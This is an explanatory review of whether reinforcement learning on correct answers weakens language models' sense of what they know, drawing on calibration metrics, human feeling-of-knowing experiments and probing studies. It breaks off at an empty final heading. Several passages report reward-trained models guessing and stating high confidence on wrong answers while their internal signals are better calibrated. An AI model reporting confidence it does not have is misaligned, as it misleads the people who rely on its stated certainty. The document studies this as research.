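# Does reinforcement learning on correct answers weaken a language model's sense of what it knows?

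## Outcome rewards, confidence and how self-knowledge is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution computed from the text so far. Developers now commonly finish training these models with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a checker scores only the final answer, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. When the checker is a program or a reference answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes RLVR as the standard method for training reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and describes the resulting models as systematically overconfident.

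Overconfidence after training doesn't show whether the model's sense of what it knows has weakened. Every model has a knowledge boundary between the questions it can answer correctly and those it cannot, and it may have an internal signal that tracks which side a question falls on. Training might damage that signal, or it might leave the signal intact and change only how it affects the answer, so that the model writes "I am 95% sure" on both sides of the boundary. The difference matters because developers can correct a distorted report only if the information behind it is still there. Psychologists make a similar distinction in people between the feeling of knowing (a judgment, before finding an answer, that one knows it) and the readiness to commit to an answer.

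### From raw text to rewards

Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token of existing text. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because their developers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. A base model can continue a document fluently, but it doesn't follow instructions reliably.

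Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still predicts tokens, but now in example answers that it learns to imitate. SFT for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million examples, many with worked solutions generated by other reasoning models. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their content, including how sure they sound. Olmo 3 is then trained on pairs of better and worse answers before RLVR.

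A common algorithm for the reward stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek used it in an unusually pure form: *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning with no SFT in between. At each step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. A rule-based check scored every attempt for correctness, with a further reward for putting the working and the answer in the required format. The algorithm then computed an "advantage" for each attempt:

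advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and that only correctness counts. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the four correct attempts and lowers it for those in the other twelve. To keep the change small, the method caps how much an attempt's changed probability can count in one update and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Olmo 3 uses a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 here.

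If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) treats this as a practical problem, because learning stalls when the attempts are too alike. It also means the correctness reward acts only on questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which are the ones a well-informed model should be unsure about. The calculation does not include confidence, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that the reward gives an uncertain model an incentive to guess.

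### Four places to look for self-knowledge

Researchers measure a model's self-knowledge using its internal activations, the probabilities and spread of its answers, the confidence it states, and whether it answers or abstains.

Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes a question. Researchers read them with a probe, a simple classifier that uses only the activations to predict a property such as whether the answer will be correct. Researchers can use the output probabilities without a probe, either by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer or by asking the same question ten times and checking whether the answers agree. Verbalized confidence is a probability or phrase of certainty that the model writes on request. Abstention is the behavior of responding "I don't know", or passing when the rules allow it.

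These readings can disagree badly. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared them in five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. The models were also given the option to answer or pass, scoring +1 for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Under that scoring, answering is better than passing on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure should never pass. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where their stated confidence was 90 or more. A third format asked for one of five verbal labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the confidence these expressed had almost no rank correlation (0.086) with probes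 that predicted whether repeated answers would differ. These are small models from a single family, and larger ones may be more coherent, but the result is a good reason to check which reading a study used before accepting that a model "knows" or "does not know" its limits.

### Calibration, discrimination and a ten-answer example

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

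Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out the usual measures, all of which need only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

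ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect AUROC is 1, and random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average.

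Take three models that each answer the same ten questions and get the same five right.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 on four right and one wrong; 0.2 on one right and four wrong | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| B | as A, with 0.99 in place of 0.8 and 0.90 in place of 0.2 | 0.445 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.95 on everything | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Model A is right 80% of the time when it reports 0.8 and 20% of the time when it reports 0.2, so both gaps are zero. Its AUROC compares each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones. Of these 25 pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence in 16, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer is higher in 1. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Model B has gaps of 0.19 and 0.70, which give an ECE of 0.445, but it ranks its answers in the same order as A, so its AUROC is also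 0.80. Model C has a single gap of 0.45, and every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Models B and C have equally bad ECE, but only C has lost the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who knows how B's scores relate to its accuracy can read 0.99 as 0.8 and 0.90 as 0.2, which recovers Model A's scores. The best correction for C is to replace 0.95 with 0.5, which brings its ECE to zero but leaves its AUROC at chance.

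A criterion is the level of confidence above which an observer commits to an answer. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates it from sensitivity, which is how well the observer tells two states apart. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) applies this framework to language models. In the same example, with a criterion of 0.5, Model A answers five questions, gets four right and abstains on the other five, while Model B answers all ten. With a criterion of 0.95, B would answer the same five as A. Model C answers either everything or nothing, whatever the criterion. A model that has stopped saying "I don't know" may therefore resemble B or C, and we can't tell which by counting its abstentions.

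A low ECE can also mislead. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers on 842 questions, after recalibrating both. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but only because it stayed close to the average accuracy. Agreement among samples scored about twice as high on resolution (0.064 against 0.032), the part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

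### What "erode" could mean

Studies that report an erosion of self-knowledge may have any of three things in mind.

The signal may be destroyed, meaning that nothing in the model still distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Neither rescaling nor a better prompt would then restore the distinction. Model C fits this description if its activations hold no more information about which questions it can answer than the 0.95 it writes when asked. But the activations could still hold the distinction, in which case only C's stated confidence has lost it.

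The signal may also become outdated because the model's knowledge has changed. Suppose Model A learns in training to answer three of the questions it used to get wrong at 0.2 confidence, but its confidence on every question stays the same. Four of the five answers in each group are now right, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.30 and AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.5. A fall in AUROC after training is therefore weak evidence that training destroyed the signal.

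Probes can help show whether training removed a model's information about its own correctness or only changed how to read it. Researchers can fit a probe before training and apply it unchanged afterwards (a frozen probe), or fit a new one on the trained model (a refit probe). If the frozen probe fails and the refit probe works, the trained model still has the information, but the old way of reading it no longer applies. If both fail, the model has more likely lost the information, though a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

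Alternatively, the signal may persist but not determine what the model says. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives an example from factual question answering, in which a reasoning model states a confidence of 90 for a wrong answer, while a linear probe on its activations at the point of answering is well calibrated across four benchmarks. This shows that a finished model's stated confidence can differ from its internal signal. Determining whether reward training caused this difference requires comparing the model before and after that training.

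### Why before-and-after comparisons are hard

Reward training is meant to raise accuracy, and the gains can be large. R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. After such a change, the questions the model still gets wrong are different and probably harder, so confidence measures from before and after training don't describe the same task. Psychologists know this problem well. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and found many strong dependencies on task performance. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper also found a strong dependence for the human counterpart of AUROC.

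Some apparent losses of self-knowledge arise only because accuracy changed. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a related model trained on reasoning examples. Accuracy on AIME problems rose from 9.7% to 65.7%, and the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.695 to 0.813. The area under the precision-recall curve for spotting errors fell from 0.959 to 0.753, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model's errors had become harder to separate by confidence. But on this measure, an uninformative confidence signal would score the share of answers that are wrong, which was about 0.90 for the first model and 0.34 for the second, so the second model beat its baseline by far more. One way to reduce this problem is to compare models on questions where their accuracy is similar. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025)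 uses two sets of factual questions on which reasoning and non-reasoning models score about the same, though the models may still get different questions right.

Grading accuracy can also change with training. Cacioli revised earlier results after finding that an automatic scorer missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because it failed to recognize the right name inside a longer sentence. With corrected labels, the model whose confidence had seemed the most informative of four dropped to third. If training changes how wordy a model's answers are, this kind of grading error will look like a change in self-knowledge.

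Base models are hard to use as the "before" model because they respond poorly when asked to state their confidence. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare a 7-billion-parameter base model with its instruction-trained sibling but could not, because the base model essentially used only two of the five labels it was offered, "certain" and "no idea". It followed the format in at least 99% of cases, so a check on formatting alone would have missed the problem. Token probabilities avoid this problem because every model has them. Some base models have also already been trained on the kinds of data used in later stages. Olmo 3's base training includes instruction data and reasoning traces, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) acknowledges that the web pages used to train DeepSeek's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

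Many reasoning models were never trained with rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek made the widely used R1-Distill models by applying supervised fine-tuning to Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar method for the Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, which were trained on the outputs and token probabilities of larger models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* includes Qwen3-14B, so a gap between that model's activations and its stated confidence can't be attributed simply to rewards, though it may have come from a larger model that was trained with them.

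Zeng and colleagues measured the effects of the training stages separately. On two sets of factual questions, a 14-billion-parameter instruction-trained model left 1,136 questions unattempted. A model of the same family and size that had been trained to imitate reasoning traces left 102, and a version of that second model with further training by reinforcement learning left 103. Comparing only the first and last models would have made reinforcement learning look responsible for a drop that had already happened before it began. These figures don't rule out that reinforcement learning reduces abstention, because there were so few abstentions left to remove after the imitation stage.

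## What makes people feel that they know something

People often fail to recall a name and still feel sure that they know it. Hart (1965) tested this feeling in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. Participants tried to recall the answers to a set of questions, judged whether they would recognize each answer they couldn't recall, and then took a multiple-choice test. In two small studies, with 22 and 16 participants, the judgments predicted fairly well which answers they would recognize. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) later found that such judgments also predict how well people relearn answers they have failed to recall. People with a stronger feeling of knowing also searched their memory for longer before giving up without a guess.

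Hart proposed that memory contains a monitor that detects whether an answer is stored, even when the person can't recall it. Such a monitor would save people the effort of searching for things they had never learned. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to the directory of a computer disk, which lists the files without opening them. If this direct-access view is right, the feeling of knowing comes directly from detecting what is in memory.

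Alternatively, people may infer what they know from cues, such as how familiar the question seems or how much it brings to mind. Hart's result is consistent with both views, because inferences from good cues would also beat chance. To tell the two views apart, an experimenter has to change a cue without changing what the person knows.

### Familiar questions with unfamiliar answers

*What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (Reder and Ritter, 1992) studied the feeling of knowing with arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, which few people know by heart. Participants saw the problems repeatedly and gradually learned some of the answers. Each time a problem appeared, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. Those who chose to retrieve then had 1.4 seconds to start answering, and those who chose to calculate had 20 seconds. The 850-millisecond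 limit was meant to be too short for anyone to find the answer before choosing, so the choice would reveal an early feeling of knowing.

The second of two experiments in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) used 18 problems over 200 training trials. Half the problems were multiplications and half used an invented operation called "sharp". To work out 52 # 34, for example, a participant added the tens digits (5 + 3 = 8), added the units digits (2 + 4 = 6), multiplied the two sums and then tripled the result (8 × 6 × 3 = 144), and gave the last two digits, 44. The experimenters also mixed in problems with the same numbers as the training problems but the other operator, whose answers nobody had learned. Participants were just as likely to choose "retrieve" for these as for the problems they had practiced. How often they had seen the parts of a problem predicted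 their choice better than whether they knew its answer.

Someone who sees 23 # 27 after practicing 23 × 27 might feel they know the answer because they mistake it for the old problem and begin to retrieve the old answer. Schunn and colleagues tested this explanation by making some problems familiar without giving people much chance to learn the answers. On five of every seven appearances of these problems, the screen went blank as soon as the participant had chosen, with no answer required or shown. The 20 participants whose data they analyzed knew the answers to 9.6% of these problems, compared with 25.9% of the ordinary ones. Yet when the researchers accounted for the total time people had spent looking at each problem, they found no difference between the two kinds of problem in how often people chose "retrieve".

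That is good evidence for familiarity as a cue, but the choices were also accurate overall. Schunn and colleagues measured this with gamma, a correlation from −1 to 1 that compares pairs of items much as AUROC does but leaves out ties. Gamma averaged 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for sharp. Familiarity worked well because people usually knew the answers to the problems they had seen most often. It failed on the problems that the experimenters had designed so that seeing a problem often didn't mean knowing its answer.

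In *Knowing we know before we know*, Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009) repeated the procedure while recording electrical activity from the scalp. Participants again made accurate choices faster than they could have retrieved the answers. Recordings on trials with successful retrieval differed from those on calculation trials between 180 and 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared, which is very early for an answer to have been retrieved. Reder was an author of all three studies, so these are not independent replications. The main comparison of brain recordings also included only 19 of the 35 participants, because nine never retrieved a correct answer in time and technical problems excluded another seven.

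Support from another laboratory came from Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (1992). Their participants learned pairs of words, in which the first word (the cue) would later prompt the second (the target). Half of the cues had already appeared in a task where people rated how pleasant words were. Separately, participants either produced the target themselves or simply read it, because producing a word makes it easier to remember. In the first two experiments the two manipulations had opposite effects:

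| Manipulation | Recall of the target | Feeling of knowing for unrecalled targets |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the cue beforehand | no effect | higher |
| Producing the target instead of reading it | higher | no effect |

If people judged what they know by checking for a stored answer, strengthening the targets should have raised their feeling of knowing, and making the cues familiar should not have. But in a third experiment, people who had failed to recall the answer to a general-knowledge question then saw either the cue or the target, and both raised the feeling of knowing. The answer may therefore contribute under some conditions, even if familiarity with the question contributes more.

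### What comes to mind, right or wrong

Familiarity can affect the feeling of knowing before a person starts searching for an answer. In his accessibility model, Koriat proposed that people judge whether they know something by how much information comes to mind during the search and how easily it comes. On this account, they have no separate way to check whether that information is correct, so a wrong fragment should strengthen the feeling too.

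In Koriat's first experiment, 30 students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second per string. After each string, they named colors for 18 seconds, reported whatever letters they could remember, estimated their chance of recognizing the string, and tried to pick it out from eight options. Unlike earlier researchers, Koriat asked for the estimate even when students had recalled all four letters correctly. Skipping those trials would have assumed that people know when they are right, which was in question.

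| Letters reported | Average estimate of recognizing the string (%) | Actual recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0 |

The estimates rose with the number of letters participants reported, whether the letters were right or wrong. When Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters got higher estimates in 19 of 20 comparisons, but actual recognition was lower in 15 of 19. On two trials, a participant reported four wrong letters, and the average estimate was 90%. Both times, the letters exactly matched the previous string.

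So why were the estimates any good? Write C for the number of correct letters, W for the number of wrong ones and R for whether the person later recognizes the string. If people respond to the total, C + W, the usefulness of their judgment depends on

Cov(C + W, R) = Cov(C, R) + Cov(W, R)

where Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise and fall together. The first term on the right is positive and the second is negative. The sum came out positive because 88.8% of the reported letters were correct, and the number of correct letters varied about three times as much from trial to trial as the number of wrong ones (a variance of 1.08 against 0.33). Simply counting the letters predicted recognition about as well as the participants' own estimates did, with gammas of 0.58 and 0.55.

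People did have some sense of when they were wrong, though. When they reported four letters, their average estimate was 88.6% if all four were right and 82.0% if some were wrong. Koriat attributes this to ease of access, since correct information tends to come to mind faster. A second experiment with 24 students and five-letter strings supported this explanation. Students started sooner on reports with fewer errors, and among reports with the same number of letters, they gave higher estimates after quick ones than slow ones (43.1% against 38.8%). The difference is small, and Koriat acknowledges that most of his evidence is correlational.

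Students with better recognition memory also made better predictions (a gamma of 0.67, against 0.40 for the others), apparently because more of what came to mind was right. The model can explain this without assuming that they were better at monitoring their knowledge. This complicates comparisons of self-knowledge before and after training, because a learner whose answers improve can look more self-aware while judging its knowledge exactly as it did before. Rahnev's finding, described earlier, that measures of human metacognition depend on task performance is a statistical version of the same problem.

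The judgments should therefore also go wrong on questions that bring mostly wrong answers to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, describe asking Israeli participants which US state contains Yale University. Nobody gave the right answer, and 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states. Those who gave no answer estimated a 45% chance of recognizing the right state, but only 8% of them did. When the question was about the College of William and Mary, participants gave no answers and rightly felt that they didn't know. They also report that Koriat (1995) found a negative correlation between the feeling of knowing and recognition on deceptive questions like the Yale one, meaning that people tended to recognize the answer less often when they felt more strongly that they knew it.

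### How familiarity and accessibility combine

Yale is a familiar name, and it brings states to mind. The College of William and Mary was unfamiliar to the Israeli participants, so they had little reason to search their memory, although they knew plenty of US states. Koriat and Levy-Sadot concluded that familiarity partly determines whether people search at all. It produces an early feeling of knowing, and if that feeling is strong enough, the person searches memory. The amount of information they find then begins to affect how strongly they feel they know the answer.

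They tested this with 18 sets of four questions. One set had questions about the composer and the choreographer of *Swan Lake*, and the same two questions about a much less familiar ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. People can name many more composers than choreographers, so the composer questions should bring more candidates to mind. The accessibility model predicts that people will be more confident when more candidates come to mind, although a careful reasoner might be less confident with more to choose from.

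Forty students estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, so 25% was the lowest sensible estimate. Their estimates averaged 49% for questions about familiar things and 33% for questions about unfamiliar ones. Estimates also rose from 38% to 45% overall when the category of possible answers was larger, but nearly all of the increase came from the familiar questions. The students gave an answer only 12.4% of the time, and three quarters of those answers were wrong. Yet after giving an answer, they estimated a 77% chance of recognizing the right one, compared with 37% after leaving a blank.

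The questions weren't perfectly matched. In a preliminary study, people had recalled more answers from the large categories, so some of the extra confidence could reflect real knowledge. But the gap in recall between small and large categories was wider for the unfamiliar questions (2.6% against 10.8%) than for the familiar ones (5.4% against 10.6%), while the gap in confidence was much smaller for the unfamiliar questions. That is hard to explain if people were judging their knowledge directly. Experiments by Schreiber and Nelson in 1998 pose a more serious challenge. Cues linked to more possible words produced a weaker feeling of knowing, though these experiments used learned lists instead of general-knowledge questions. More candidates may therefore not always raise confidence, and the accessibility model doesn't specify precisely when competition between them should lower it.

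### Easy answers

Ease of retrieval also affects people's confidence in the answers they give. In experiments that Kelley and Lindsay published in 1993, participants read a list of words before a general-knowledge test. The list contained the right answers to some questions and plausible wrong answers to others. Participants gave an answer more often, more quickly and more confidently if they had read it beforehand, whether it was right or wrong. Reading the answer had made it easier to retrieve, and people took that ease as a sign that they knew it.

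Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) found that how easily an answer comes to mind can mislead people about whether they will remember it. People answered easy general-knowledge questions and then predicted whether they would later be able to recall each answer without seeing the question. They gave higher predictions for answers they had found quickly, but later recalled more of the answers that had taken them longer, probably because a longer search is more memorable. Benjamin and colleagues still consider fluency a reasonable cue in general, since something that comes easily now will usually come easily later. It misled participants because this pattern didn't hold for the later test.

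Across these experiments, familiarity, amount and ease are informative because of how people normally acquire knowledge, but each can mislead when something else produces it. A training method that makes answers come more easily without making them more often right could weaken a model's self-knowledge in the same way.

### Payoffs move the decision to answer

After judging how likely an answer is to be right, a person must still decide whether to say it. The Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?* describes this as a choice between volunteering a memory ("oh, hello Fred!") and withholding it. The choice depends on how confident the person is and on their criterion, which is how confident they need to be before answering. Payoffs can change the criterion.

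The clearest demonstration that people's decisions to answer follow their confidence comes from Koriat and Goldsmith (1996). Participants first answered every general-knowledge question, guessing where necessary, and rated their confidence. They then went through the questions again with money at stake and permission to pass. A wrong answer cost some participants as much as a right one earned, and cost others ten times as much. An ideal player would answer only when more than 50% confident under the first rule and more than about 91% confident under the second. People facing the heavier penalty answered fewer questions and got a larger share of them right. In both groups, the decision to answer followed confidence very closely. But holding back unsure answers improves accuracy only if confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On deceptive questions it barely did, and being allowed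 to pass improved accuracy little.

Schunn and colleagues' model of the arithmetic task makes the same separation in an equation. Each problem has an activation A, which grows as the person sees the problem and its parts more often. Each person has a threshold T. The probability of choosing "retrieve" is

P(retrieve) = N[(A − T) / σ]

where N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and σ sets how noisy the decision is. Schunn and colleagues set σ to 45 for everyone and fitted thresholds between 30 and 200 to Reder and Ritter's participants. Take two people for whom a problem has an activation of 100. One with a threshold of 70 would choose "retrieve" about 75% of the time, and one with a threshold of 130 about 25% of the time. They are equally familiar with the problem and differ only in how readily they act on it.

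The model accounted for 85% of the variation in the participants' choices. It still accounted for 54% when the researchers shuffled its predictions for each person across trials, which preserved people's thresholds but removed the link to particular problems. Much of the apparent difference in what people feel they know was therefore a difference in their thresholds.

An unintended result in Reder and Ritter's first experiment is even closer to what a correctness reward might do. The experiment used both addition and multiplication, and the payoffs strongly favored fast correct answers given after choosing "retrieve". Many participants realized that they could add quickly enough to meet the deadline, so they chose "retrieve" for every addition problem and calculated the answer anyway. These choices no longer showed what they remembered, though their memories were presumably no worse. The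 experimenters had to replace addition with the sharp operation to get a usable measure.

Payoffs can affect confidence itself as well as the decision to answer. In a 2018 study by Lebreton and colleagues, people judged visual patterns and then rated their confidence, with money depending on the accuracy of the rating. Higher stakes improved some aspects of that accuracy, but the prospect of winning money raised confidence and the prospect of losing it lowered confidence. The task tested perception rather than memory, but the result is a reason not to assume that rewards affect only the criterion for answering.

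### Practice can make people underconfident

Koriat, Sheffer and Ma'ayan found in 2002 that practice made people underconfident about what they would recall, even though it makes material more familiar and fluent. Their participants studied the same word pairs over several rounds, predicting after each study period which pairs they would recall and then taking a test. The predictions were about right or slightly too high on the first round, but clearly too low from the second round on, because recall improved faster than people expected. The effect persisted across changes in feedback, study time and incentives for correct recall.

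Over the same rounds, people's discrimination improved, meaning they got better at telling which pairs they would remember, but they got worse at saying how many. These two aspects of self-knowledge can therefore move in opposite directions during learning. Finn and Metcalfe's later explanation is that people base the new prediction largely on whether they recalled the pair last time and give too little credit to what they have learned since. This resembles the outdated signal described earlier.

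### What to expect from a learner rewarded only for right answers

RLVR usually scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so the model's best strategy is to answer everything. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, its best criterion, the confidence it requires before answering, is zero. The human evidence suggests that the criterion can fall this way without any loss of discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If only the criterion changes, the model should abstain far less often, but its confidence, where it can still be measured, should rank right answers above wrong ones as well as before.

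Reward training repeatedly uses certain kinds of problem. If a model's confidence rises with the familiarity of a question, this training should make it overconfident on questions that resemble its training problems but have different answers. The effect might barely change average calibration on an ordinary test, so researchers would have to look for it with altered problems, much as Reder and Ritter did by switching the operators.

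On Koriat's model, discrimination will often improve on material the learner masters, simply because more of its answers are right. Discrimination should suffer on deceptive questions, where wrong answers come easily. The effect of fluency depends on which answers training makes easier to produce. If right and wrong answers become easier by the same amount, confidence will be too high but will still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If training favors wrong answers that look like rewarded ones, confidence will also become worse at separating right from wrong. And if the learner's confidence lags behind its improving accuracy, as in the word-pair experiments, training could leave it underconfident for a while. The human findings therefore don't support predicting that rewards for correctness will always produce overconfidence.

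The analogy is weakest on the most important question here, which is whether training that moves the criterion also changes monitoring. Koriat and Goldsmith's participants heard the payoff rules and adjusted their behavior within a session. Their knowledge didn't change, and new rules would presumably have moved the criterion back. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, which hold its knowledge along with whatever tracks that knowledge. Experiments on people show that a criterion can move separately from monitoring, but they can't show that it will do so under gradient updates.

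Reder and Ritter's participants also learned differently from a model in outcome-based training. They saw the correct answer after a trial and could study it, so familiarity and knowledge usually grew together. The model gets a score for its own attempts and may never see the right answer to a problem it keeps failing. A language model also has no obvious equivalent of drawing a blank, since it can always produce a next token. It normally spends about the same amount of computation on each token, however easy the question is. Token probability is the nearest thing it has to ease of retrieval, but the two may not behave alike.

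Psychologists had to rely on behavior to argue against direct access, while researchers can inspect a language model's activations. A model might have something closer to Hart's monitor than people do. But a probe that predicts correct answers could also be detecting how familiar the question looks. Such a probe would predict correctness well on ordinary questions and fail on Reder and Ritter's switched ones.

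## Signals inside a model that track what it knows

If a language model has information about whether it can answer a question, that information should appear somewhere in its activations. Researchers have looked for it with probes, then tried to determine what the probes detect and whether the model uses it.

### Building a probe for correctness

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a probe that uses only the question. They tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, mainly on TriviaQA, a large public set of trivia questions. Their method has five steps:

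1. Ask the model thousands of questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each question, before the model starts its answer.
3. Average the activations over the questions the model got right, and separately over those it got wrong.
4. Subtract the "wrong" average from the "right" average to get a direction, w.
5. Score each new question by how far its activations, h, lie along that direction from the midpoint of the two averages, μ.

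The score is

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 2) for questions the model got right and (1, −2) for those it got wrong. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new question with activations (3.5, 1) scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.4, which puts it on the side of the questions the model can answer. One with activations (1, 0) scores −0.9. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

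This score only ranks questions. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which fits its own direction and converts the result into a probability. They can then measure the probe's calibration as well as its discrimination.

About 160 questions were enough to train a probe with robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues then gave their trivia probe a harder test by applying it to different kinds of questions, about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and who won Olympic medals. They compared it with the models' stated confidence and with classifiers that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate model. Measured by AUROC, where 100 points is perfect, the probe beat the best of these by 5 to 18 points on cities, 10 to 22 on birth years and 4 to 15 on medals.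 On TriviaQA itself, however, a text-only classifier did slightly better than the probe, apparently because much of what makes a trivia question hard for a model is visible in the question's text.

The trivia probe also failed on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Orgad, Toker and colleagues likewise found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (2025) that probes for errors transfer between tasks only when the tasks need similar skills. A model may therefore have several signals of correctness, and a probe that fails on a new task may detect a different signal from the one that tracks correctness there.

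### Probes and stated confidence in reasoning models

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares a probe with the confidence that two reasoning models state, Qwen3-14B and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual sets, ten times per question. The researchers fitted a logistic probe on 10,000 separate TriviaQA questions, using activations from the point between the model's reasoning and its answer, and then applied it unchanged to the other three sets. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

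| Question set | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model was badly overconfident on the harder sets, while the probe's estimates stayed close to the model's actual accuracy. But a low ECE is easy to achieve when nearly every answer is wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, estimating 0% for every answer would have given an ECE of 0.066, slightly lower than the probe's.

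AUROC is more informative here. With Qwen3-14B, the probe scored 0.913 on EntityQuestions and stated confidence scored 0.812. On NQ-open, the scores were 0.826 and 0.705. With Ministral on SimpleQA-Verified, they were lower, at 0.628 and 0.531. The probe did better than stated confidence in all 24 comparisons of ECE, AUROC and Brier score across the two models. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers scored each method on the attempts it covered, and Qwen3-14B gave a usable confidence in only 72% of its attempts at NQ-open.

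The probe also had the advantage of learning from thousands of marked answers, while the stated confidence got no such correction. That could explain much of the difference in ECE, but less easily the difference in AUROC, which rescaling doesn't affect.

Probes beat chance from the early layers and worked best about 60 to 65% of the way through the network. Probes on layers closer to the output transferred less well to the other question sets, so a method that uses only the model's output may miss some of what the middle layers contain. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. This was still a better result than the question-only probe's on GSM8K, perhaps because this probe used activations from after the model had worked through the problem.

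In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast world events with a method based on RLVR. Probes on the model's activations were much better calibrated than its stated confidence. A reward-trained model can therefore contain a usable signal that its stated confidence doesn't match.

### Before and after working out an answer

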